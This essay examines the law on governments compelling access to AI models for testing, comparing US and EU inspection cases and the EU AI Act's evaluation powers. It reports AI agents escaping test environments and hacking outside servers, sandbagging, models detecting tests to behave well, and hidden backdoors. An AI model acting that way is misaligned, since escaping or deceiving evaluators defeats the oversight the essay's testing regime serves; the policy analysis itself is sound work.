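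Even then, the government would have to explain why it could not ask a judge first. Surprise mattered in the scrapyard case because stolen parts could be gone within hours. A developer could also swap a dangerous model for a safer one, but the agency could order it to keep a frozen copy and give the court a cryptographic hash, a short code that changes if anyone alters the file. This would protect the evidence, as an officer guarding the hotel register would. Surprise would matter more if officials suspected a company of hiding a model, but they could then seek a warrant without notifying the company.

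### Demands for documents

Courts require less of officials who demand documents. Two Supreme Court cases set the standard. In *Oklahoma Press Publishing Co. v. Walling* (1946), the Labor Department wanted a newspaper publisher's records to find out whether federal wage law covered the publisher and whether the publisher had broken it. The justices held that the department did not first need evidence of a violation. In *United States v. Morton Salt Co.* (1950), the Federal Trade Commission had ordered salt producers to report how they were complying with an earlier order. The justices allowed this too, and said that an agency may investigate merely because it wants assurance that nobody is breaking the law.

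In *See*, the justices summarised these cases as requiring that a subpoena be limited in scope, relevant in purpose and specific enough that compliance is not unreasonably burdensome. The company can also challenge the subpoena in court before it faces a penalty. A demand for a developer's own hacking evaluations, or for its records of who can access the model's weights, would almost certainly meet this standard if a statute authorised it.

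The government would therefore like to describe model weights as a document, since they are a file that a company can copy in hours. But the document cases assume that the agency wants information, and weights are also a working tool. If the agency wants to know how well a model hacks, getting the weights is more like getting access to a laboratory than getting a lab report, so a court should apply the stricter rules for inspections. However, no Supreme Court decision requires a court to see weights that way.

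Two other decisions show that the document standard has limits. In *United States v. Powell* (1964), the Supreme Court said that a court should not enforce a tax summons issued to harass a taxpayer or pressure him in another dispute. That would help the developer whose chatbot had annoyed a minister, if it could prove that motive. In *Airbnb v. City of New York* (2019), a federal trial judge temporarily blocked a law requiring home-rental websites to send the city detailed records on their listings every month. The judge found the demand probably unreasonable, partly because it covered so many records, continued indefinitely and gave the companies no chance of prior review. Although only a trial court's decision, it is a rare example of a technology company resisting a continuing demand.

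### How much the purpose of a search matters

In the American cases, purpose matters most when officials move from regulation to criminal investigation. The U.S. Supreme Court distinguished the two in *Michigan v. Clifford* (1984). A family's house had burned while they were away, and investigators entered hours later without consent or a warrant. In the basement they found fuel cans and a crock pot wired to an electrical timer, which showed where and how the fire had started. Then they searched the rest of the house.

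The lead opinion held that an administrative warrant is enough if the primary object of a search is to find the cause of a fire, but that officials need a criminal warrant, supported by evidence of a crime, if the primary object is to gather proof of arson. The investigators had neither. Once they had found the cause in the basement, they needed a criminal warrant to search upstairs, because that search could only have been for evidence of arson.

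This reasoning applies well to testing. An agency that has learned what it needed to know about a model's hacking ability, but keeps its copy running for an intelligence unit, is like the investigators in *Clifford* who went upstairs. The analogy suggests the agency should need fresh authority, although *Clifford* concerned a home, which American courts protect more strongly than a business.

The Court accepts aims that overlap from the start much more readily. The scrapyard owner in *Burger* argued that New York's inspections were really criminal searches. The justices answered that a state can fight car theft through both regulation and criminal law, and that the two may share an ultimate purpose. Police officers could carry out the inspections and use evidence of other crimes that they came across during a proper inspection. A US law on AI testing could therefore aim to reduce hacking,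 use inspectors from a police agency and lead to prosecutions without failing for any of those reasons.

These cases distinguish regulation from criminal investigation, but they hardly address what happens when an agency passes lawfully obtained material to a spy agency, a trade negotiator or a military buyer. The Fourth Amendment mainly controls how officials obtain material. If they obtain a model's weights lawfully, an American developer would have to rely on other law, chiefly the testing statute itself, to limit how the government later uses them. The best-known constitutional alternative is the rule in *Ruckelshaus v. Monsanto* (1984), under which the government may have to pay for some uses of trade secrets.

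### The European cases

European law gives more weight to the purpose officials state at the beginning. Most of the EU cases concern competition law, because the European Commission has long had power to search companies for evidence of cartels.

In January 1987 European Commission officials arrived to inspect Hoechst, a German chemical company they suspected of fixing plastics prices. Hoechst refused to admit them without a search warrant, and the Commission imposed a daily penalty. In *Hoechst v Commission* (1989), the EU's Court of Justice upheld the inspection. It held that the right to respect for the home did not cover business premises, but that EU law still protected companies from arbitrary or disproportionate intervention. The Commission had to state the subject and purpose of an inspection, so that the company could see why it was justified and how far it had to cooperate. It also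 had to say clearly what it suspected, but it did not have to reveal its evidence. Officials could look for documents within the stated subject even if they could not identify them in advance.

That last point helps testers, who can rarely list every prompt they will need in advance. They would have to name the ability they were looking for, but could then search for it fairly freely.

The European Court of Human Rights, which is separate from the EU, later gave businesses more protection. In *Société Colas Est v France* (2002), French inspectors had raided 56 companies on the same day in a bid-rigging inquiry and taken thousands of documents. No judge had approved the raids, and the inspectors alone decided their number, length and scope. The court held that the right to respect for the home can cover a company's offices, and that France had violated that right.

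The Court of Justice took account of this a few months later in *Roquette Frères* (2002), which concerned a search of a French starch producer. When the Commission asks a national judge to authorise a forced search, the judge must check that the search is neither arbitrary nor disproportionate to the subject of the inquiry. The Commission must explain its reasonable grounds for suspicion, but the judge cannot demand its whole file or decide that the inquiry is unnecessary. This approach would suit AI testing, because a judge could assess whether an order went too far without needing to know how to evaluate a model.

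European courts, unlike the court in *Patel*, accept that proper review after an inspection can make up for the lack of a warrant. In *Delta Pekárny v Czech Republic* (2014), a bakery company had been fined for obstructing an inspection by the competition authority. The European Court of Human Rights found a violation because no judge had authorised the inspection, no court had properly reviewed afterwards whether it was necessary, and no rules provided for destroying the copies that officials took. Allowing review to come afterwards matters a great deal for model weights. If a court rules six months later that an agency should never have had a bakery's emails, the agency can return them and leave them out of its case. It can delete weights too, but by then someone may have copied them or spent six months using them.

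Two further cases help a government that wants a full copy. In *Bernh Larsen Holding v Norway* (2013), tax officials demanded a copy of everything on a server that several companies shared. The human rights court accepted this, largely because the companies could complain, the copy stayed sealed while they did so, and the officials had to destroy it after their review. In *Nexans v Commission* (2020), the Court of Justice allowed the Commission to copy data at a cable maker's offices and examine it in Brussels, with the company's lawyers present. So European judges do not object to copying as such. But in both cases the officials were searching the data for relevant documents and had no use for the data as a whole.

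#### Information found by chance

The EU rule on information that inspectors were not looking for comes from *Dow Benelux v Commission* (1989), which arose from the same plastics inquiry as *Hoechst*. The Court of Justice held that the Commission may not use information from an inspection for any purpose other than the one it stated, but may open a new inquiry to check or complete information it found by chance.

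This compromise avoids two problems. If officials could use everything they found, a stated purpose would not restrain them once they were inside, and the company would have to defend itself on matters it had not been told were under investigation. If officials had to ignore everything outside that purpose, a company could protect a second offence by keeping evidence of it with evidence of the first. In a 1992 case about Spanish banks, the Court of Justice said that national authorities need not suffer "acute amnesia" about information that companies had given the Commission. The authorities could not use it as evidence, but could treat it as a reason to start their own proceedings.

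To open a new inquiry, officials must state a new purpose and show why it justifies another intrusion, and the developer may be able to challenge the inquiry in court. Suppose testers examining a model's hacking ability notice that it also gives unusually good advice on growing a dangerous virus. Under the *Dow Benelux* approach, the testers could report this and officials could seek an order for a biological evaluation by qualified testers, but officials could not fine the developer based on a few alarming answers from the hacking test.

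The discovery must also be accidental. In March 2011 the Commission inspected the German railway company Deutsche Bahn over suspected discrimination in the price of electricity for trains. Before the inspection, it had told its officials about a separate complaint against a Deutsche Bahn subsidiary that ran freight terminals. The officials found documents about the terminals, and the Commission used them to order two more inspections. In *Deutsche Bahn v Commission* (2015), the Court of Justice annulled both later orders because the officials had known about the second suspicion beforehand and the first order had not mentioned it. Of these cases, this one is the closest to mission creep. It also shows how a company might prove mission creep, since the decisive evidence was what the Commission had told its officials before the inspection. A developer challenging a test therefore has reason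 to ask for the testers' instructions.

American law is looser here. Officials can generally use evidence they come across in a valid inspection, as they did against the scrapyard owner, but they need new authority to expand the search. They could therefore use the virus advice in an enforcement case, but would need separate legal authority to run a systematic biological evaluation.

The European rule also has a weakness, because *Dow Benelux* relied partly on a clause in the EU's competition regulation that restricted the use of information from inspections. Without such a clause, a court might still infer a similar limit from a company's general rights of defence, but a drafter would be unwise to count on it.

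### An order for a year's use of the weights

Suppose a new law lets an agency "examine advanced AI models to protect national security". The agency orders a developer to deliver a full copy of its newest model's weights within 48 hours. Officials will run the model on government computers for a year and test it continuously for any ability that seems important, and any department may take part. The developer will owe $1 million for each day of delay, and the law provides no way to object. A court could work through the order like this:

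1. Does the law authorise it? Probably. Examining a model plausibly includes running it, and protecting the public from dangerous models is a substantial government interest on either side of the Atlantic.

2. Can the developer object before it has to pay? It can't, so the order fails in the United States under *Patel*. It would probably fail in Europe too unless a court could fully review it afterwards. The legislature could cure this defect with a paragraph giving the developer two weeks to go to a judge.

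3. Does the exception for closely regulated industries rescue the order? Almost certainly not. Even if AI qualified, the order would fail the third condition in *Burger*, because the law sets no limits on time, place or scope.

4. Why did the agency choose this developer? The order gives no reason. Under *Barlow's*, the agency would need either specific evidence about the model or a neutral plan that covered it.

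5. Is the purpose clear enough? "National security" and "any ability that seems important" tell the developer almost nothing. The order fails the *Hoechst* test. In *HeidelbergCement v Commission* (2016), the Court of Justice annulled even a demand for information because the Commission's reasons were too vague. An American judge would have similar difficulty in finding any scope or object to put in a warrant.

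6. Does the agency need the weights? Here the two systems may part. A European court reviewing proportionality would ask whether API access could answer the question. The US Supreme Court has repeatedly said that a reasonable search need not be the least intrusive one available, so an American court might let the agency take the weights if it gave a sensible technical reason. In *Michigan v. Tyler* (1978), though, the U.S. Supreme Court accepted that what officials must show can vary with the intrusiveness of a search, and few demands on a developer would be more intrusive than this one.

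7. Can the testing last a year? The inspections in the leading American cases were separate visits, even when they were frequent. Federal inspectors visited underground mines at least four times a year, but they did not move in. A court would probably want an end date tied to a particular question, with a new application if the agency needed longer.

8. What about other departments, and the copy afterwards? European courts would object to uses outside the stated purpose and to the lack of any rule on deletion. American constitutional law offers much less help, and this part of the order might survive there.

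The agency could keep much of its plan by narrowing its request to the only question it has stated, which is whether the model can break into the control systems of power stations. It could explain why testers cannot find this out through API access, name the testers, and ask a judge for 30 days with a frozen copy of the model that it must then delete. Such an order would stand a good chance in either system.

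### Questions that the precedents leave open

Nobody knows whether an American court would treat a year of testing as one search or as thousands. It might even decide that the search ends when the agency receives its copy of the model, and that running the model afterwards only uses something the government already holds. The Fourth Amendment would then place little limit on the tests themselves, and the developer's protection would depend on the terms of the original order. A developer should therefore contest those terms before it hands anything over.

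Where the weights are stored may also matter. Many developers keep them on computers owned by cloud companies such as Amazon, Microsoft and Google, and an agency might send its order to the cloud company instead of the developer. Lu (2025) argues in *Compute Monitoring* that customers who encrypt their data can still reasonably expect privacy, but that basic facts like how much computing power they used get weaker protection. Courts have not settled whether encrypted data is protected in this way. A testing law could avoid the question by requiring officials to serve the order on the developer, which has the most reason to challenge it.

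A legislature might also require a licence before release instead of creating a search power. In *See*, the justices said they were not questioning licensing schemes that require an inspection before a company markets a product, and left challenges to be decided case by case. Mark and Scher (2025), in *Governing AI R&D*, think that American courts would probably uphold an approval system for models if Congress clearly authorised it, and that the constitutional right to free speech probably does not protect weights. A licence would give the government more leverage, since a company that refused the test could not sell the model. But it would be a poor fit for models that developers use only internally, and it wouldn't necessarily justify taking a full copy of the weights when a smaller test would be enough.

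These safeguards are hardest to apply when the purpose of a test is secret, because each depends on a judge, and usually the company, being able to learn what officials are looking for. An intelligence agency may reply that naming the model ability it fears would reveal what it knows about an enemy's plans. American judges review some classified surveillance requests in private, so a court could probably review a testing order the same way. But the developer would then have to argue about the test's scope without knowing its purpose, and courts have not decided in any of the inspection cases whether that counts as a real chance to object.

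## How the EU ties a demand for access to a stated purpose

Since 2 August 2026, the European Commission has been able to order a company to give examiners access to its AI model and to fine it for refusing. This is the clearest example of a compelled-testing power in force. Officials must state a purpose for every demand, but the rules limit what they can demand much more than how they can use what they learn.

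The power covers general-purpose AI models, which can do many kinds of tasks and which other companies build into their products. The AI Act puts the strictest duties on providers of models with "systemic risk", meaning roughly that the models are capable enough to cause serious harm across the EU. The act presumes that any model whose training took more than 10^25 operations is that capable.

The EU amended the act in July 2026 with the Digital Omnibus on AI, which took effect on 27 July, according to the law firm Lewis Silkin's *The Digital Omnibus on AI enters into force today* (2026). It postponed the rules for high-risk AI systems and gave the AI Office some separate new powers. However, *Digital Omnibus on AI*, an independent guide to the amendments, lists no changes to the articles on testing models. The European Commission's *Article 91*, *Article 92*, *Article 93* and *Article 101*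 pages give the official wording as of 27 July and mark nothing as amended.

### From documents to fines

The Commission normally starts by requesting information under Article 91. It may ask a developer for the technical documentation that the act already requires the developer to keep, and for any other information necessary to assess compliance. The request must state its legal basis and purpose, specify the information required, set a deadline, and mention the fines for incorrect or misleading answers. The AI Office can choose to hold a "structured dialogue" with the developer before the request is sent.

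To examine the model itself, officials need one of the two grounds in Article 92. They can evaluate a model to check compliance if the information obtained under Article 91 is insufficient. They can also evaluate a model with systemic risk to investigate systemic risks at EU level, in particular after an alert from the act's scientific panel of independent experts. In both cases the AI Office must first consult the AI Board, which represents the member states.

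The act requires officials to try documents first only when they are checking compliance. To investigate a systemic risk, they can demand access to the model without doing so. That makes sense when nobody has measured a dangerous ability yet, because the developer would have no documents about it. But an official who can't show that a developer's documents are insufficient could avoid the requirement by describing the same inquiry as an investigation of systemic risk, a term that covers serious threats to health, safety, public security and fundamental rights.

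A request for access to a model must state the legal basis, the purpose and the reasons, set a deadline for providing access, and mention the possible fines. A request for documents must state its purpose but not its reasons. The purpose is what officials want to find out, and the reasons are why they think they need the model to do so. Under the EU case law on inspections, a court could annul a request that was too vague on either point.

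Under Article 93, the Commission can ask the developer to reduce a systemic risk only if an evaluation has raised a "serious and substantiated concern". It can also ask the developer to restrict, withdraw or recall the model where this is necessary and appropriate. This power is harsher, yet it does not expressly depend on an evaluation. If the developer offers during a structured dialogue to reduce the risk, the Commission can make that commitment binding and close the matter.

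Under Article 101, the Commission can fine a company that refuses access up to 3% of its annual worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. A developer with a turnover of €20 billion would risk a fine of up to €600 million. The Commission must first send the company its preliminary findings and hear its answer, and the EU's Court of Justice can then cancel, reduce or increase the fine. These articles don't let officials enter a data centre and copy the weights themselves, so a company that thinks a demand is unlawful can refuse access and contest it, but it risks the fine if it is wrong.

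### How far the access can go

Article 92 mentions access through APIs "or further appropriate technical means and tools, including source code", and leaves the details to the European Commission, which set them out in *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026), in force since 10 August. The Commission therefore wrote many of the limits on its own power, although a committee of member states gave its opinion on them.

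Each decision requesting access must specify the technical means, tools, components and conditions, including the time limit for providing access. It may also set minimum speeds, so that a developer can't satisfy the order with a connection too slow to test anything. The access must be "appropriate to the objectives of the evaluation", and it may include:

- use of the model through an API
- internal access
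- source code
- model weights
- the infrastructure that hosts the model
- the ability to inspect and modify the system's state while testers interact with the model

The regulation adds that access may include, but is not limited to, every level of access the developer gives its own employees. This covers almost every kind of access, since some employees of an AI company can retrain its models or copy the weights. Officials can also have the developer stop logging their access if the integrity of the evaluation requires it.

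The word "appropriate" is the main limit on this list, but it is a weak one. In EU law a measure is appropriate if it can achieve its aim, and necessary if nothing milder would achieve it. A copy of the weights is nearly always appropriate, because testers can learn from it almost anything they could learn through an API.

A developer that wants to limit access has better arguments under other rules. The same regulation requires the developer to open the elements "necessary" for the evaluation, Article 78 of the act lets authorities request only strictly necessary data, and EU courts expect any intrusion on a business to be proportionate. A court would probably read these rules together and ask why a less intrusive form of access wouldn't be enough. But the sentence that officials will consult when they choose the level of access uses a weaker word than "necessary".

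### Outside experts and the developer's chance to comment

The Commission may appoint independent experts to run an evaluation. It can choose them through an open call, from a standing list, from the scientific panel or through public procurement. It must consider their ties to any AI developer over at least the previous 12 months, as well as any earlier evaluations they did for the Commission. Each expert must declare their interests, keep the developer's secrets and maintain proper security.

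A developer may send reasoned comments about an expert whom it considers unqualified or biased. The Commission may then dismiss the expert if the comments "manifestly and unequivocally prove" the point, which is a hard test to pass. (The dismissal clause cites the wrong paragraph, but its meaning is clear enough.) The regulation has an easier test, serious doubt about an expert's independence, but it applies only when circumstances have changed. If an expert had an undisclosed business link to a competitor from the start, the developer would apparently have to pass the harder test.

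The developer has no guaranteed chance to comment on the demand before it arrives. The structured dialogue would be the natural place to argue that API access is enough, but the AI Office decides whether to hold one. Once the demand arrives, the developer can ask for more time. The right to be heard begins only when the Commission has issued preliminary findings that could lead to a fine, and the developer then gets at least 21 days to submit up to 50 pages of comments. The Commission judges these objections to its own demand, so a developer that wants a neutral decision-maker has to go to court.

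### What changed after the consultation

The Commission published a draft in March 2026 and invited comments. Digital Watch's *European Commission consultation closes on draft AI Act procedure rules* describes its contents. Two industry groups wanted narrower access: the software association BSA (2026), whose members include OpenAI and Microsoft, and CCIA Europe (2026), which represents computer, communications and internet companies. Uuk (2026), in *Feedback on the Draft Implementing Regulation on Evaluations and Enforcement Proceedings*, supported broad access on behalf of the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that works on large-scale risks from technology.

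| Issue | Draft | What respondents wanted | Final text |
|---|---|---|---|
| Link between access and purpose | A list of possible access, with no necessity test according to BSA | BSA: only what the stated purpose makes necessary and proportionate | Access must be "appropriate" to the evaluation's objectives |
| Weights and employee-level access | On the list | BSA: remove both. Uuk: keep both | Both remain |
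| Dialogue before a demand | No requirement | BSA: make it compulsory | No requirement |
| Objections to experts | No formal route | CCIA Europe: a right to object | The developer may send reasoned comments |
| Experts' interests | No compulsory declaration | Uuk: public declarations, and a 12-month ban on joining a developer afterwards | Compulsory declaration, no ban |
| Deletion by experts | No specific rule | CCIA Europe: a strict duty | Article 78's deletion duty covers experts |
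| Time to answer preliminary findings | At least 14 days | CCIA Europe: four weeks, or up to two months in complex cases | At least 21 days |
| Publication of results | No rule | Uuk: edited summaries | No rule |

The industry groups won several procedural points but lost the argument about weights. BSA had warned that a European power to take weights would set a precedent for governments with weaker security or less respect for the law. It also argued that the AI Office could answer all of its questions through controlled API access, joint tests or secure computing environments. The general-purpose AI code of practice, a voluntary guide to complying with the act, does not require companies to give outside evaluators their weights.

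The warning about precedent is sound, but the claim that milder access is always enough is doubtful. Uuk cites a 2025 evaluation of OpenAI's o3 model by METR, which reported that its tests were "not robust to sandbagging by the model", meaning deliberate underperformance. Uuk attributes this to the testers' lack of access to the model's internal reasoning. That is a reason to give testers more than an ordinary API, but it does not show that they needed a copy of the weights.

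Uuk also wanted the regulation to say that officials could test a version of the model without safeguards. The final text doesn't, but the Commission could probably demand such a version anyway, because the list of types of access is open-ended and developers must not leave constraints in place that "materially impede an appropriate evaluation". A filter that refuses every question about hacking plainly impedes a test of hacking ability.

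The two sides disagreed most sharply about interim measures. Under the final text, the Commission can act before it opens formal proceedings, including by keeping a model off the market, if there is an urgent risk of serious damage and it appears at first sight that the developer has broken the act. CCIA Europe argued that the act gives such emergency powers only over AI systems, the products built on models, and that an implementing regulation cannot create new ones. Uuk wanted the power to go further and to continue after proceedings open. CCIA Europe's legal point is serious, and a court may have to settle it. The power is still useful, because officials who are tempted to demand everything at once when a risk seems urgent can temporarily stop a release without taking the weights.

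### What the Commission may do with what it learns

Article 78 of the act (reproduced in the Future of Life Institute's *Article 78*) is the main rule on information once officials have it. Authorities may request only data that is "strictly necessary" for assessing risk and exercising their powers. They must protect it with adequate cybersecurity and delete it as soon as they no longer need it for the purpose they obtained it for. They must also keep trade secrets and source code confidential.

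Oxford Law Blogs (2025) argues that the "strictly necessary" test, which the act doesn't define, sets too high a bar for regulators. The post treats the phrase as a condition for disclosing information, but in Article 78 it limits what authorities may request. A regulator that can explain why it needs something should be able to meet this test.

None of this limits the Commission to using information for the purpose it stated. The European Commission's *Recital 167*, which gives the reasons for Article 78, also concerns confidentiality. The only explicit use restriction in the implementing regulation, Article 8(10), applies to companies facing a fine and their advisers, who may use documents from the Commission's file only for that case and related proceedings under the act. The Commission officials who compiled the file face no equivalent restriction. The drafters could have filled this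 gap by copying the clause in the EU's competition regulation.

The EU AI Act restricts use of the model more tightly than use of the findings. Article 92 allows the Commission to request access "for the purposes of paragraph 1", which are checking compliance and investigating systemic risks. If officials used that access to have the model write software for another department, they would exceed their power under the article.

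Findings are harder to restrict to the stated purpose. The AI Office might learn from an evaluation that one company's model is far better than its competitors' at repairing old government software, which the Commission department that buys software would find useful to know. Article 78 forbids disclosing the company's secrets, but it is unclear whether passing a finding from one part of the Commission to another counts as disclosure. The deletion duty may not help either, because it covers "data collected", and officials could say that they produced the test results rather than collected them.

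Article 78 also allows sharing outside the Commission. It preserves the existing rights and duties of EU and national authorities to exchange information and issue warnings, and it lets the Commission give confidential information to regulators in other countries under agreements that protect it adequately. Such sharing is sensible for a risk that crosses borders. Recipients must keep the information secret, but the article doesn't limit what they may use it for.

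A court could fill some of the gap by applying the *Dow Benelux* rule, which bars using inspection material for other purposes. Until one does, the Commission can fill it case by case by writing a use restriction into each access decision.

### Two requests for the same worry

Imagine that the AI Office worries that a model can escape from a sealed test environment and attack outside computers. The two invented requests below both respond to that worry. The first is defective:

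> Under Article 92 of Regulation (EU) 2024/1689, the Commission requests access to Model M to evaluate its safety and its effects on the security of the Union. Recent incidents in the sector have raised concerns. Within five working days, the provider shall supply the model weights, the source code and all access its employees have. Access shall continue until the Commission completes its work. The Commission may share its findings with other departments as appropriate. If the provider does not give access, the Commission may fine it under Article 101.

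The second is much better:

> The Commission makes this request under Article 92(1)(b) and (3) of Regulation (EU) 2024/1689. Model M is a model with systemic risk, and the AI Office has consulted the AI Board. The purpose is to find out whether Model M, while working on software tasks in a sealed environment, can escape and gain access to other computers. In September the provider reported that an agent running on Model M had entered another company's server. The provider's reply to our request under Article 91 covers 40 test runs, all with safeguards on, so it does not show what the model can do without them. The provider shall give API access to the public version and to a version with reduced refusals, including the model's recorded reasoning, with capacity for 200 simultaneous runs. The Commission does not request weights or source code, because testers can observe escapes without them.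 Four AI Office staff and one outside expert, named in the annex, will carry out the tests. The expert's declaration of interests is attached. The provider shall open access within 15 working days, and access ends 30 days later. The Commission will use the results only to assess this risk and decide on measures under Article 93, and will delete the data when that decision is final. Any wider access or other use requires a new decision with its own reasons. If the provider fails to give access, the Commission may impose a fine under Article 101 of up to 3% of annual worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

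The first request has something under every heading that Article 92 requires, but "safety" is not a question that a test can answer, so nobody could say when the evaluation had finished or whether a particular experiment fell outside it. The second request contains a question that a test can answer, so the developer could point to paragraph 2 and object if the testers started asking Model M about viruses.

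The defective request also cites Article 92 as a whole, so the developer cannot tell which ground the Commission is relying on. To check compliance, the Commission has to show that the documents were insufficient, which the developer can contest. To investigate systemic risk, it has to show that the model belongs in the systemic-risk category. The request's reasons are also too general, since "incidents in the sector" would justify the same demand to every developer in Europe. The second request cites an incident involving this model and a specific gap in the developer's answer.

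A precise question determines the level of access needed. Whoever wrote the second request had to consider whether the weights would help and explain why they would not, whereas whoever wrote the first only copied the longest items from the regulation's list.

Some of the best parts of the second request go beyond what the law requires. The Commission must set a deadline for opening access, but neither the act nor the regulation expressly requires a date for ending it, and neither requires the use restriction in paragraph 7. These promises cause delay if testers find something alarming on day 29, because officials need time to write a second decision. But the officials will already have the evidence to justify it, and in a real emergency they can ask for the model's withdrawal or consider interim measures.

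The second request could still fail to answer the Commission's question, because Model M might detect the test and behave well throughout the 200 simultaneous runs. The recorded reasoning might reveal this. If it didn't, the Commission would have a specific reason to ask for deeper access.

### Use of the powers since August 2026

The AI Office began by asking for documents. It sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August, three weeks after its enforcement powers took effect, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. Each was titled "Simple request for information", although the act allows fines for ignoring one. Developers of models with systemic risk got extra questions about their additional duties. Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner for technology, confirmed that week that the requests concerned cybersecurity,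 safety and copyright, according to Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité*. The requests may have gone to more than 30 developers, the figure given by the Spanish technology site TIC's en la Web in *Bruselas manda sus primeras cartas del AI Act* (2026).

On 11 September a Commission spokesman said publicly that the Commission could evaluate models, require developers to reduce risks and, in extreme cases, recall a model (Cornelißen, 2026, *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf*). He was responding to a question about OpenAI's agents, one of which had escaped its test environment that summer and hacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. An Anthropic model had also gained unauthorised access to three outside organisations.

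In October Virkkunen said that the AI Office had sent requests about security, external evaluation and monitoring. The office sent them to OpenAI and Anthropic because it considered the documents the companies had volunteered insufficient, according to Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026), which relays a Euronews report. The Commission had followed up by late November, asking both companies how many incidents there had been, where they had affected the EU and what the companies had changed, according to Uuk (2026) in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*. It also asked about reports that new models are becoming harder to monitor.

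Nobody has publicly reported a demand for access to a model under Article 92. In an open letter described in the newsletter, three civil society groups, joined by several researchers and members of the European Parliament, urged the EU to follow its information requests with evaluations and, if necessary, fines and removal from the market. Their letter suggests that they knew of no evaluation either. The AI Office has appointed a lead scientific adviser to support model testing, so it may be preparing for an evaluation.

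The summer's incidents would give the Commission a strong reason to demand access, but perhaps a weak legal basis. Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) reports doubts about whether the act covers models that escape from a test environment. The act mainly regulates models that companies put on the EU market, and a developer could argue that an unreleased model in its own laboratory isn't one of them. The Commission could reply that developers must manage systemic risks throughout a model's life, including before release. If a court agreed with the developer, the Commission could still test the model, but it might have to wait until the model was released.

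## Choosing the least access that answers the question

Once officials know what they want to find out, they have to decide how much access to the model their testers need. The EU's list of possible types of access ranges from an API to the weights, but it doesn't match each type to the questions it suits. A sensible rule is to start with the lowest level of access that could answer the question, and to grant more only when testers can name something they failed to learn at that level.

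### What each level shows and exposes

Ordinary API access lets testers use the model as a customer would. They can find out how the product behaves and whether its safeguards work, but not what the model could do if it didn't refuse. Limits on how fast customers can send requests may also prevent testers from running enough tests. This level of access exposes little of the developer's property, but the developer can read whatever the testers send.

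To provide a safeguards-off version, the developer supplies a variant of the model without refusal training and turns off the separate programs that filter its inputs and outputs. This removes most refusals, and testers still work through the API. They often ask for the model's recorded reasoning too, which helps them tell a refusal from real inability. Testers can't use this version to judge how safe the public product is, and they can still miss an ability that the model hides or that only further training would bring out.

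The main danger is that the tester now has a working attack tool. *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a malicious evaluator who uses one to help with a cyberattack. Honest testers can also have accidents. *UK AI tests found 19 unauthorized agent actions* (eSecurity Planet, 2026) reports that the British institute counted 19 unsanctioned actions by AI agents during permissive hacking tests in July. But the developer keeps the weights and can close the connection.

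Fine-tuning means training a model further on examples that the tester chooses. Testers can also do this through an API, uploading the examples while the altered copy stays on the developer's computers. Fine-tuning shows whether a little extra training brings out a dangerous ability or undoes the model's refusals, which matters most if customers can fine-tune the model too. A positive result can be hard to interpret, because the testers may have taught the model something it didn't know. The training examples are also sensitive, since anyone who obtained them could use them to remove the safeguards.

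Access to internal states lets testers see some of the numbers that the model computes while producing an answer. With limited access, they might see only the probability that the model gives each possible next word, which lets them estimate with fewer runs how often it would behave in a certain way. With fuller access, they can look for patterns that tend to appear when a model is deceiving someone. Finding such a pattern is a reason to investigate further, but it doesn't prove deception. Access to internal states also puts the developer's trade secrets at greater risk, because outsiders can work out parts of a model's design from the probabilities alone and might reconstruct some of the weights with deeper access.

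For on-site use of the weights, testers go to the developer's premises and run their own software directly on the model. Weapons inspectors have a similar practice called managed access. Testers can try experiments that no API offers, such as changing the model's internal states while it answers. They still depend on the developer to load the right model, and the developer may learn their methods. The testers will leave without a copy of the model, but they will know more about the developer's systems than they could have learned through any API.

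At the last level, the developer transfers a copy of the model to the government. Testers can then do everything above for as long as they like, without the company watching, and can repeat an old test exactly. But the product that customers use also includes filters and monitoring on the developer's servers, and testers can learn little about how well those work from a copy of the weights. A transfer also makes theft and use for other purposes easier, because the developer does not run the government's copy.

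### Is API access enough?

*Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper, Ezell and colleagues, 2024) makes the best-known case that rigorous audits need more than black-box access, which lets testers see only what goes into a model and what comes out. Black-box testers can try only a tiny share of the inputs a model might receive, so their results depend heavily on how good they are at writing prompts. A model could also contain a backdoor, a hidden trigger that switches on bad behaviour, and these testers would have to guess the trigger. Testers who can see the model's internals can search more efficiently, for instance by calculating which changes to a prompt push the model towards a forbidden answer.

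This is an argument for letting testers see inside a model, which doesn't require giving them a copy of it. Charnock and colleagues point out that a developer can offer many of the same tools through an API, or on its own premises, while the weights stay on its servers.

*From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) starts from black-box access, which it treats as the minimum for an informative audit. It lists three advantages: black-box access carries fewer risks than deeper access, works on any kind of model, and shows how the system would really behave. It then examines the contexts in which auditors need more. The two papers are compatible, but the question of when auditors need more than black-box access is the more useful one for somebody drafting a testing order.

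The work of 2026 tries to answer it by grading access. Charnock and colleagues propose three levels for outside evaluators:

- **AL1** gives API access to the model before release, including a safeguards-off version, its recorded reasoning and versions from earlier in training. They think it suits minor updates and models that pose little risk.
- **AL2** adds fine-tuning, next-word probabilities and the filters' responses, and might suit a model that is much more capable than the last one.
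- **AL3** adds full access to internal states and custom training methods. It might suit a model whose release depends on the result.

None of these access levels requires the developer to hand over a copy of the model. Even AL1, the lowest, gives much more access than a customer gets, so an agency offered "API access" should ask which kind.

Charnock and colleagues think AL2 is feasible for developers today. The case for AL3 is less certain because, when they wrote in January, no outside evaluator had tried that depth of access on a closed commercial model. The evidence for its benefits also came only from models with published weights. They treat time and background information as separate from model access. Under the EU's code of practice, at least 20 working days is appropriate for most evaluations, yet outside evaluators had a week or less with Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5.

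Giving testers more time may often reveal more than giving them deeper access. In April 2026, Claude Mythos Preview became the first model to finish an earlier simulated attack on a company network, succeeding in 3 of 10 attempts, according to the AI Security Institute. If 30% was its true success rate, a team with time for only three attempts would have had about a one-in-three chance of seeing only failures. But more time can't replace every kind of access, because a backdoor may stay hidden from black-box testers however long they look.

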